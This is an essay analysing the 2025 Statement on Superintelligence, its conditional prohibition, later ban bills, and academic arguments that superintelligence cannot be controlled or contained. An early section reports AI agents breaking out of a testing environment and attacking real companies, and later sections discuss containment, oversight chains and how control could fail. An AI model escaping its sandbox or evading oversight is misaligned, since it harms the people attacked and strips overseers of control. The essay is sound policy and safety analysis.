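# Superintelligence bans whose conditions may never be met

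## The 2025 Statement and the charge that it hides a permanent ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a short public appeal for a ban on building AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, released it on 22 October 2025. Its single operative sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must have reached a "broad" consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The sentence gives no date or duration for the prohibition and does not specify who would impose or lift it.

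Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the morning of the launch. The Future of Life Institute's own press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after the launch. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed by launch day. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, soon reported over 50,000 signatures. The count on the institute's signature page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's identical petition.

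The signatories are an odd mixture, as the organisers intended. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the choice of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Donald Trump's supporters. The signatories had different reasons for supporting the thirty-word statement. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that the proposal is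 a ban in the usual sense.

The institute also released a US poll at the launch. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The 64% figure is evidence of support for a conditional ban, but it does not show how many of those respondents would support a permanent one.

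### Superintelligence, control and consensus

The preamble to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Cognitive tasks are roughly whatever people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, writing software, planning a military campaign or persuading a voter. A system that beat every living mathematician but ran a company worse than a competent manager would not qualify. Hardin's release has a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all", and legislators have since set other thresholds.

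The signatories left "controllably" undefined. In ordinary use, people control an AI system if they can get it to do what they intend, and can correct it or switch it off when it does something else. Present systems don't always meet this standard. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that in the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and attacked real companies, though people contained them afterwards. The worry is that a superintelligence would be better at planning than its overseers, and so better at getting around them. Any control would therefore have to work even though the overseers were less clever than the system.

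Scientific consensus exists when the great majority of researchers competent to judge a claim accept it on the evidence, even if a few dissent. Climate scientists, for example, agree that human emissions warm the planet. The Statement sets no threshold for "broad" and no rule about whose opinion counts, but its condition is met only if researchers expect that superintelligence *will* be built safely. Knowing of a safe method would not be enough if they also expected some developer to ignore it.

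### A clock and a condition

The institute had made a different kind of request in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Wozniak.

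The 2023 letter was aimed at work that companies were about to do, while the 2025 Statement leaves existing models alone and covers only the development of superintelligence. The important difference here is how the two restrictions end. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, a period that would pass whatever anyone learned in the meantime. The pause could have run longer, but someone would have had to say how much longer, or on what ground. The Statement's prohibition stays in force until two conditions are met, and if they never are, it continues without anyone having to extend it.

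Politicians do not always distinguish between the two requests. A March 2026 draft Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement directly after the pause letter in a single list of expert warnings.

### The charge

Some researchers argue that nobody can control a superintelligence. They cite theoretical limits on predicting what a program will do, and the difficulty a less capable party would have in controlling a more capable one indefinitely. Some of them mean that control is impossible in principle, however much time and research goes into it, while others mean only that it is impossible in practice with current or foreseeable methods.

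Put the stronger of those claims next to the Statement and a short argument follows:

1. Controlling a superintelligence is impossible.
2. So there will never be broad scientific consensus that someone will build it safely and controllably.
3. So the condition for lifting the prohibition will never hold, and the ban will never end.
4. So the people behind the Statement are asking for "never" while saying "not yet".

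Two very different critics could use this argument. An opponent of any ban can say that the condition sounds reasonable but has no real effect, and that many of the tens of thousands of signers might have refused to sign a plainly worded demand for a permanent ban. Someone who wants superintelligence banned permanently can accept the whole argument and criticize the Statement as timid. If the honest answer to when superintelligence may be built is "never", this critic thinks, campaigners should say so and stop implying that enough safety research will one day make it permissible.

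The argument also shifts from machines, scientists and the future of a rule in lines 1 to 3 to what certain people mean by their words in line 4. Line 4 follows from line 3 only if those people believe line 1, or at least ought to have seen where it leads. A signatory who thinks control is hard but achievable within thirty years is sincerely asking for "not yet". If that signatory is wrong about control, then without anyone having lied, the ban will be permanent in effect, meaning that it will never end whatever its text provides.

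So there are three questions here, and a person can answer each of them without being committed on the others.

The inference can hold or fail regardless of anyone's sincerity, because it depends on whether control is impossible, whether scientific opinion would follow the facts, and whether anything else could end the ban.

Whether the wording is honest depends on what the drafters and signers believed, and on what an ordinary reader would take "not lifted before" to mean. The wording could be honest even if the inference holds, as in the case of the optimistic signatory. But suppose a campaigner is privately certain that control is impossible, is mistaken, and chose the conditional sentence because it would collect more names. Then the wording could be misleading even though the inference fails.

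Whether advocates should speak differently depends only partly on honesty. Even if their conditional sentence is perfectly honest, they might do better to campaign for an outright ban, whose text names no condition or date for ending it, because it is simpler to explain or harder to water down. They might also do worse, by losing every supporter who hopes for a safe superintelligence eventually. Bengio, for one, wrote in the release about what the world must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he probably wouldn't sign a call never to build it.

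### Ban proposals in late 2026

When the Statement appeared, the choice between a conditional ban and a permanent one affected only the wording of an open letter. Within a year, legislators in two countries had bills for a ban before them, and the American bill would openly make it permanent.

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI, according to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day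 later.

The pause also has a condition, but a government could meet it by hiring people and writing rules, which would not produce the scientific consensus that the Statement requires. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust each year.

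Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence itself. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone built. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". US foreign policy would also seek a ban in all other countries.

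The definition in the bill's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than the Statement's, which is significantly outperforming all of them at essentially everything. A lawyer could fairly argue that some models already on sale come close to the bill's bar. The bill would therefore prohibit more than the Statement and, unlike the Statement, would not provide for the prohibition to end.

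In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, drafted the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, calls it the first bill in the world to prohibit superintelligence. He rejects the proposals for "pacing" that the heads of several AI companies made that month, because he thinks approaching superintelligence more slowly would not reduce the danger. He also cites the 2025 Statement as evidence of momentum for an international ban. He describes it as a call for prohibition and does not mention its conditions.

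Sobel's bill defines the AI it would ban by its effects. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it targets AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. On one reading, the ban would not cover a system that people could reliably control, so the definition would serve part of the purpose of the Statement's condition. On a stricter reading, the capability is enough even if people could reliably control the system, so the ban would also cover a safe superintelligence.

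More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a former defence secretary compared the threat from superintelligence with that of nuclear war and urged a ban. The second reading, the Commons' first debate on the principle of a bill, was scheduled for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government help, and Mondaq's writers expected this one to get little further.

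The American bill was also unlikely to pass from the start, though its chances improved a little when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* collected the renewed demands for a ban that followed. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can formally declare one, and no vote followed the speech. As Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Sanders means to bring it back in January, when Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor. They can give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote, but only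 the president can sign it, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models.

Some supporters of a permanent ban give reasons that sound provisional. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) quotes Sanders conceding that the experts' fears may all be "misplaced" and adding that he would "rather be safe than sorry". In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

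## What makes a ban permanent

The word "permanently" in Sanders and Casar's bill would have little legal force if the bill passed, because a later Congress could repeal the law like any other statute. A conditional ban that everyone respected could easily outlast it. How long a ban lasts depends partly on its terms for ending and partly on whether people later respect or repeal it.

### Four kinds of ban

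A *time-limited* ban lapses on a set date or after a set period unless someone renews it. A *conditional* ban stays in force until a stated condition holds. An *indefinite* ban has no stated end, but the body that made it can repeal it at any time by its normal procedure. An *entrenched* ban is one that its makers deliberately made hard to repeal, for instance by putting it in a constitution that only a supermajority can amend, or in a treaty that the parties can change only unanimously.

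The first three definitions concern whether and how a ban's text provides for it to end, while entrenchment concerns how hard that text is to change. A ban can therefore be entrenched and also fit one of the first three definitions. Article I of the US Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment of that clause before the same year, so the restriction on Congress was both time-limited and entrenched. The Sanders–Casar ban would be indefinite but not entrenched.

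"Conditional" can also describe a restriction that begins when a condition is met. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which a network of government safety institutes could pause a company's work if they judged the risks unacceptable. This section uses "conditional" to describe restrictions that have conditions for being lifted, as in the Statement.

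### Permanent in effect

A ban ends when the thing it prohibits becomes lawful again, and a ban that is permanent in effect never reaches that point. If a company secretly builds a superintelligence in breach of a ban, the ban has failed, which may matter a great deal more, but it has not ended. Any of the four kinds can turn out to be permanent in this sense, and any of them can turn out not to be:

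| Kind of ban | How it could last for ever | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited | Legislators renew it every time it is about to lapse | They let it lapse |
| Conditional | The condition never holds, or nobody acts when it does, and nobody repeals the ban anyway | The condition holds and someone lifts the ban, or legislators repeal it without waiting |
| Indefinite | No later government has both the wish and the votes to repeal it | A later government repeals it |
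| Entrenched | Its opponents never assemble the majority they need | They do, as opponents of America's constitutional ban on alcohol did in 1933 |

Nobody can tell from a ban's text whether it will be permanent, because that depends on whether it is ever lifted. The row for conditional bans is directly relevant to the charge against the Statement. Line 3 of that argument infers "the ban will never end" from "the condition will never hold", but a legislature could repeal the ban even if the condition is never met.

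### "Not lifted before"

The Statement's operative words set necessary conditions. A necessary condition is one without which an outcome cannot happen (or, in a rule, may not happen), while a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. For example, a passport is necessary for most international flights, but owning one is not sufficient to board.

Write L for "someone lifts the prohibition", C for "the scientific consensus exists", and B for "the public buy-in exists". The Statement demands

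L → (C ∧ B)

Under the Statement, governments may lift the prohibition only once there is scientific consensus and public buy-in, but they are not required to lift it then. Even if both conditions were met, a government could keep the ban for another century and still comply.

An outright ban satisfies the Statement, because a prohibition that is never lifted cannot be lifted too early. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore comply with it, and someone who wants a permanent ban can sign the same Statement as someone who wants thirty years of research before the ban is lifted.

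The slave-trade clause had the same form. From 1808, the Constitution allowed Congress to prohibit the trade but did not require it to. A ban still required a separate act, which Congress passed in 1807 to take effect on the first permitted day.

Paraphrases of the Statement tend to lose this. Hardin's press release describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". A shop that is closed until Monday opens on Monday, so "until" usually marks where a restriction stops as well as how long it must last. The release also replaces a consensus about safety with safety itself, which is a different condition. (Whether readers hear an "until" in "not before" anyway is a question about honesty, and comes later.)

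A smaller gap is that the wording doesn't require the consensus to still exist when the ban ends. Suppose a consensus forms in 2040, collapses in 2043 when somebody finds a flaw in the safety argument, and a government lifts the ban in 2045. The government has followed the literal wording, because there was a consensus before it lifted the ban. The signatories presumably meant that the consensus should still exist, but a drafter turning their sentence into law would have to add that.

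The bigger omission is protection against repeal. The Statement is only a demand about what governments should do. If a parliament enacted it word for word, a later parliament could repeal the whole act, including its conditions, even if the science had not advanced. A government that had joined a treaty on the same terms could withdraw. Either would go against what the signatories asked for, but nothing in the Statement would prevent it. Only entrenchment would make repeal harder, and the signatories did not ask for that.

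### Whether a condition can hold, and who decides

A condition can end a ban as its drafters intended only if it can be met, people can tell when it has been met, and someone has the authority to declare that it has. A condition can have any of these properties without the others.

Everyone understands that a ban "until pigs fly" is permanent. The condition would be easy to check, but it can't come true. Even so, people could dispute whether it has been met. In 1909 the British aviator John Moore-Brabazon put a piglet in a basket, tied the basket to his biplane and took off. A lawyer could argue that this flight met the condition, and someone would need the authority to rule that passengers don't count.

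Suppose a government closes its border until researchers find a cure for a new disease. Nobody knows at the outset whether a cure is possible. If there is one, clinical trials can show that it works, and a drug regulator can certify it. But a drug might cure seven patients in ten, and unless the law names the regulator as the judge, the two sides will disagree about whether that counts as a cure. If the disease is incurable, the closure could last forever even if everyone acted in good faith.

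The hardest case is a condition that nobody knows is impossible. Ancient Greek geometers looked for a method of dividing any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. If a Greek city had banned something until a geometer found one, the condition would have been impossible from the first day, but the city's rulers could have kept the ban in good faith for about two thousand years. Rulers who read Wantzel's proof and left the condition unchanged would have been choosing to make the ban permanent.

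An impossible condition would not have guaranteed that the city's ban lasted, either. Amateurs announced so many angle trisections that the Paris Academy of Sciences refused in 1775 to examine any more. A gullible judge could have accepted one of these and ended the ban.

The Statement's consensus condition is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it depends on what scientists believe. If superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle, scientists might still wrongly agree that someone will build it safely. That consensus would meet the condition as written, even if whoever judged it was not gullible. Surveys could show roughly how many researchers agree, but someone would still need the authority to decide whether that was enough.

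In Hardin's release, another signatory, the nuclear policy specialist Jon Wolfsthal, opposes unleashing such technology "until and unless developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control. This condition specifies whose knowledge counts, but it leaves the decision to the people with the most money at stake.

### Impossible conditions in civil law

Lawyers have long had to decide how to treat a promise that depends on something impossible. The civil codes of continental Europe distinguish a *suspensive* condition, which must be met before an obligation begins, from a *resolutory* condition, which ends an existing obligation when it is met. Under Article 1354 of the Italian Civil Code, an impossible suspensive condition makes the contract void, while an impossible resolutory condition is treated as if the parties had never attached it.

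If someone agrees to buy a house on the condition that she first swims the Atlantic in a day, there is no contract. But if she rents the house under a lease that ends when she makes that swim, the lease is valid and the clause about swimming has no effect.

The law is often more lenient about impossible conditions in gifts and wills than in contracts. Under Article 900 of the French Civil Code, an impossible condition attached to a gift or legacy counts as unwritten, so a nephew who is left money on condition that he swim the Atlantic inherits it anyway. The Roman jurist Gaius reported in the second century that his own school upheld such legacies and the rival school held them void, and he admitted that it was hard to find a good reason to treat legacies differently from contracts.

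The Statement's prohibition looks most like an obligation with a resolutory condition, because it binds people now and the condition concerns its ending. But a resolutory condition ends the obligation automatically, while the Statement's conditions only permit someone to end it. Under the Italian rule, if the consensus condition were impossible, it would have no effect and the prohibition would become indefinite. The prohibition would not be entrenched, so legislators could still repeal it.

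One could also describe the same policy as a permission to build superintelligence that begins once there is consensus. The condition is then suspensive, and because it is impossible, the permission is void and nobody may build. But somebody could instead apply the French rule for gifts to the permission, removing the impossible condition and leaving the permission in force. Developers could then start at once, as they could if a court voided the whole prohibition because of its impossible clause.

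The reasons behind the rules help to choose between these results. The traditional reason for voiding a sale that depends on an impossible condition is that the parties cannot seriously have meant to be bound. Courts uphold legacies with impossible conditions because a dead person cannot rewrite a will. Neither reason supports letting developers start work. A safety condition is meant to protect everyone else, and if control is impossible, they are in more danger than the drafters feared. Lifting the ban on that ground would be like approving a drug because no trial could show it to be safe. The Italian rule for resolutory conditions, which would strike out the condition and keep the ban, fits best.

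Doing this quietly could be unfair to legislators who voted for the ban only because it had a way out. In a similar situation, French courts annul a whole gift if an impossible condition was the giver's decisive reason for giving. Annulling a safety ban would be reckless, for the reason just given, so the sensible remedy is to keep the ban in force and hold a new vote on it as an openly indefinite measure.

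All of this applies only if someone can show that the condition is impossible to meet. Courts do not excuse a party because a condition has turned out to be very difficult, so the doctrine would cover superintelligence that is uncontrollable in principle but not superintelligence that is uncontrollable only in practice. A ban therefore remains conditional unless there is a proof of impossibility like Wantzel's.

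### How actual proposals end

The proposal that looks most like a time-limited ban is *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding extinction by AI that ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024. In its summary, they call for a response that "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years", and they predict that their measures, if governments carry them out properly, would stop anyone from building superintelligence for that long. The summary gives no date after which anyone may build it, though people often describe the plan's first phase as a 20-year moratorium.

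Miotti explained the 20-year figure in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He called it a "forcing function" because a definite figure makes planners check whether each measure would really hold for that long. He settled on 20 because governments are slow and people underestimate how long big projects take. He agreed with the host's suggestion that, in principle, nobody should build superintelligence until the problems are solved, and that 20 years gives people something to rally around. He also said that the plan's last phase aims at transformative AI as a tool for people, not superintelligence. On this evidence, the plan is effectively an indefinite ban that uses 20 years as a planning target.

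In a July 2026 plan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, propose that the development of superintelligence be spread not over a single year but over "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). This is closer to a speed limit than to any of the four kinds of ban, because the plan still ends in superintelligence.

Scholefield and colleagues found both unconditional and conditional bans among earlier treaty proposals. Tolga Bilge, who also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had proposed an unconditional ban on training any system with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Scientists would not have to agree about the mechanisms for this ban to end, but somebody would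 still have to decide what is adequate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the fullest attempt to turn the Statement into law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, tracks AI chips and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote the Statement and offer their draft as an illustration of how its prohibition could work in practice.

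They intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous". They think the halt may need to last for decades, because a pause of, say, five years might not be long enough, but they do expect it to end. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents the ban as "breathing room" for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. The possible conditions they list for lifting the restrictions are more demanding than the Statement's. These include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the field's methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The details are open to debate, and world leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

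Those conditions appear as advice in the commentary, not in the draft articles on revision and duration. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration". Under Article XIV, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the agreement by consensus. Meeting the conditions would therefore be neither legally necessary nor sufficient for lifting the prohibition. The two governments could agree to remove it before alignment was solved, and either could keep it in place by objecting, even if every condition had been met. In the terms used here, the draft is indefinite and entrenched.

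The right to withdraw is limited. A country could leave on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms treaties. During those months it would have to disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or hand them over to Council-approved control. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would still be a legitimate target for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

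Treaties of unlimited duration do end, as Scher and colleagues point out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar danger for their own draft agreement. Leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

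## From "uncontrollable" to "never lifted": the argument premise by premise

The charge against the Statement gets from "nobody can control a superintelligence" to "the ban will never end" in three lines, and it leaves out several premises on the way. Suppose that governments have enacted the Statement's prohibition. The full argument is then:

1. Superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle: no method would control it, however much time and research went into finding one.
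2. Building it "safely and controllably" requires the kind of control that premise 1 rules out.
3. Scientists will not reach a false consensus, meaning broad agreement that superintelligence is safe when it is not.
4. Nothing except meeting the condition will end the ban.

Therefore, the ban is permanent in effect.

The argument is valid. If premises 1 and 2 are true, nobody will ever build superintelligence safely and controllably, so any consensus that somebody will do so would be false. Premise 3 rules out a false consensus, so the consensus condition never holds, and under premise 4 nothing else ends the ban. Public buy-in alone would not lift it, because the Statement also requires consensus.

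### The halting problem

The best-known argument for premise 1 comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops". The predictor would be wrong about this program either way, so no such predictor can exist.

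Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result from stopping to harm. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and always works out, in a finite time, whether running R on D would harm people. A perfect containment system would use this checker to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. To show that there can be no such checker, they construct a program called HaltHarm:

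1. HaltHarm takes any program T and input I, and runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, so that this step harms nobody.
2. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to run a routine that does harm people. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches that routine.

HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops. Running the checker on HaltHarm would show whether T stops, for any T. The checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no general procedure can contain it.

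The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can be right about all programs, but leaves open whether people can predict any particular one. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and exits will stop. Engineers can also design a system so that they can prove how it will behave, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already do this for train scheduling.

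A containment system can also block every harmful program without judging every program correctly. The system in the paper has to allow a program if and only if it is harmless. Turing's theorem does not rule out a more cautious system that allows a program only if someone supplies a proof, checkable by computer, that it is harmless. This system would block many harmless programs for lack of a proof, but it would never allow a harmful one as long as the definition of harm was right.

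Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by saying that verification works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the whole world as its input. They may be right, but that is an engineering forecast, and it does not follow from their theorem. The hardest part of proving a superintelligence harmless might well be defining "harm" precisely, and their proof assumes a definition.

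People can sometimes settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, as one of the paper's own examples has since shown. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether the record holder of size five, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver, because about 40 other programs had not been resolved. In 2024 an online collaboration worked through the remaining cases and proved that it was. Size six looks far harder, since one of its programs poses a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to solve since the 1930s. The difficulty of proving what a program will do can therefore grow very quickly with its size.

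The theorem also applies to any ordinary laptop with enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They also point out that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent, which follows from a related result called Rice's theorem. If this kind of undecidability made control impossible, it would also make a ban on superintelligence impossible to enforce.

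### Four kinds of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He tries to show that every form of control fails. He distinguishes four kinds by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

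| Kind of control | What the car does | Why Yampolskiy thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Literal obedience is unsafe, and no system can obey every order |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | It trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | It makes the same trade, with more left to the car's judgement |
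| Delegated | Drives to the gym before the passenger says anything, because exercise would do him good | The car is in control and the passenger is not |

Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so it is out of control either way. His argument against delegated control addresses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that those wiser people would have different values from ours, so the AI would have to force their values on us or replace us with people who liked those values.

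The "Disobey!" paradox shows that nobody can obey every possible order, which is as true of soldiers as of machines. If a car replied that the order made no sense and waited for another, its passenger would still be in control in the ordinary sense, able to correct it or switch it off. The case against the two intermediate kinds of control is weaker still, because Yampolskiy's only objection is that they guarantee nothing. He sets out to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He accepts that they might find an equilibrium by giving up some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. In his shorter version of the argument, Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he calls this equilibrium "our best chance to protect our species", a view that is hard to use as grounds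 for a permanent ban.

The survey also collects impossibility results from other fields. For example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. If people had to regulate everything a superintelligence does, they would need a model of it, which they couldn't hold in their heads. But how much they would need to understand depends on what they are trying to prevent. A thermostat can keep a room warm without modelling anything else that happens there.

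Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, because a solution to the hardest case would also solve the easier ones. But control could be impossible for that system and still possible for a superintelligence that could not alter itself. He replies that progress will eventually force people to face the worst case. Even so, a government lifting a ban could permit one well-understood design and keep prohibiting the rest.

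He is right that nobody has proved control is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible either. He says himself that the status of the problem is not known "with any degree of confidence".

### Small failures over unlimited time

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, grants that people might control a superintelligence at first, and argues that they could not do so for ever. His argument concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without human help and that keeps learning, and so keeps changing:

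1. Controlling such machinery means measuring its effects on the world, comparing them with the effects people want, and correcting the differences.
2. No controller can track all of those effects. The controller is itself made of parts that affect the world, and adding monitors to watch those parts only adds more parts.
3. Some changes therefore escape correction. Those that help the machinery survive and copy itself will accumulate, as in natural selection, even if no AI has survival as a goal.
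4. Computer hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. As the machinery reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, the planet eventually becomes unlivable for humans.

Ellen compares hoping for permanent safety to hoping for a perpetual motion machine. His mentor, Forrest Landry, estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

The mathematics behind the simplest version is easy. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study chains of AI systems in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. Suppose that people start a new chain at regular intervals of length τ, and that each has a probability p of failing and losing control for good. The probability that people still have control after time t is then

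P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 1% and the interval is a year, the probability of keeping control falls to one half after about 69 years and to roughly 1 in 23,000 after a thousand. A smaller p slows the decline, but the probability still tends to zero.

But the formula assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that the chance of losing control is 1% in the first century and halves each century after. The total chance of ever losing control is then at most 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ...). Small risks add up to certain failure only if their sum grows without limit. A superintelligence that shared human aims might reduce the risk in this way, because it could foresee the drift that Ellen describes and design its successors to resist it.

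Ellen doubts that the risk would fall. Safeguards use up resources, so he expects parts that escape them to outcompete parts that don't. He also points out that error correction works best when the error is easy to define. Engineers can detect a flipped bit by comparing copies, but it is much less clear what counts as an error in something a neural network has learned. These are good reasons to worry about self-reproducing machines, but they don't establish a level of risk that no design could get below. Without that, the argument doesn't show that control is impossible. The argument also doesn't cover a superintelligence that people run for ten years on a particular problem and then switch off.

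A related argument from logic concerns an AI that designs its own successor. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* invokes Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acted only on proofs would therefore struggle to show that it could trust a successor at least as powerful as itself. But the designers might only need a proof that the successor cannot do certain things, such as copy itself to another computer, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid all proofs of that kind.

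### Uncontrollable in practice

Many people who call superintelligence uncontrollable mean only that nobody could control it with present methods or any now in sight. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on two uses of "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says he has always used it in the second way. He has said that if humanity had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about its chances. MIRI's draft treaty is consistent with this, since it allows for a halt of several decades and suggests what researchers should achieve before the halt ends.

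Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in the essay *Control Inversion* that the builders of a superintelligence would lose power by building it. The newsletter Import AI summarised the essay as saying that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people rather than grant it to them. The essay's subtitle refers to the agents "we are racing to create", so the claim is about where the present race leads, and other ways of building AI might have a different result.

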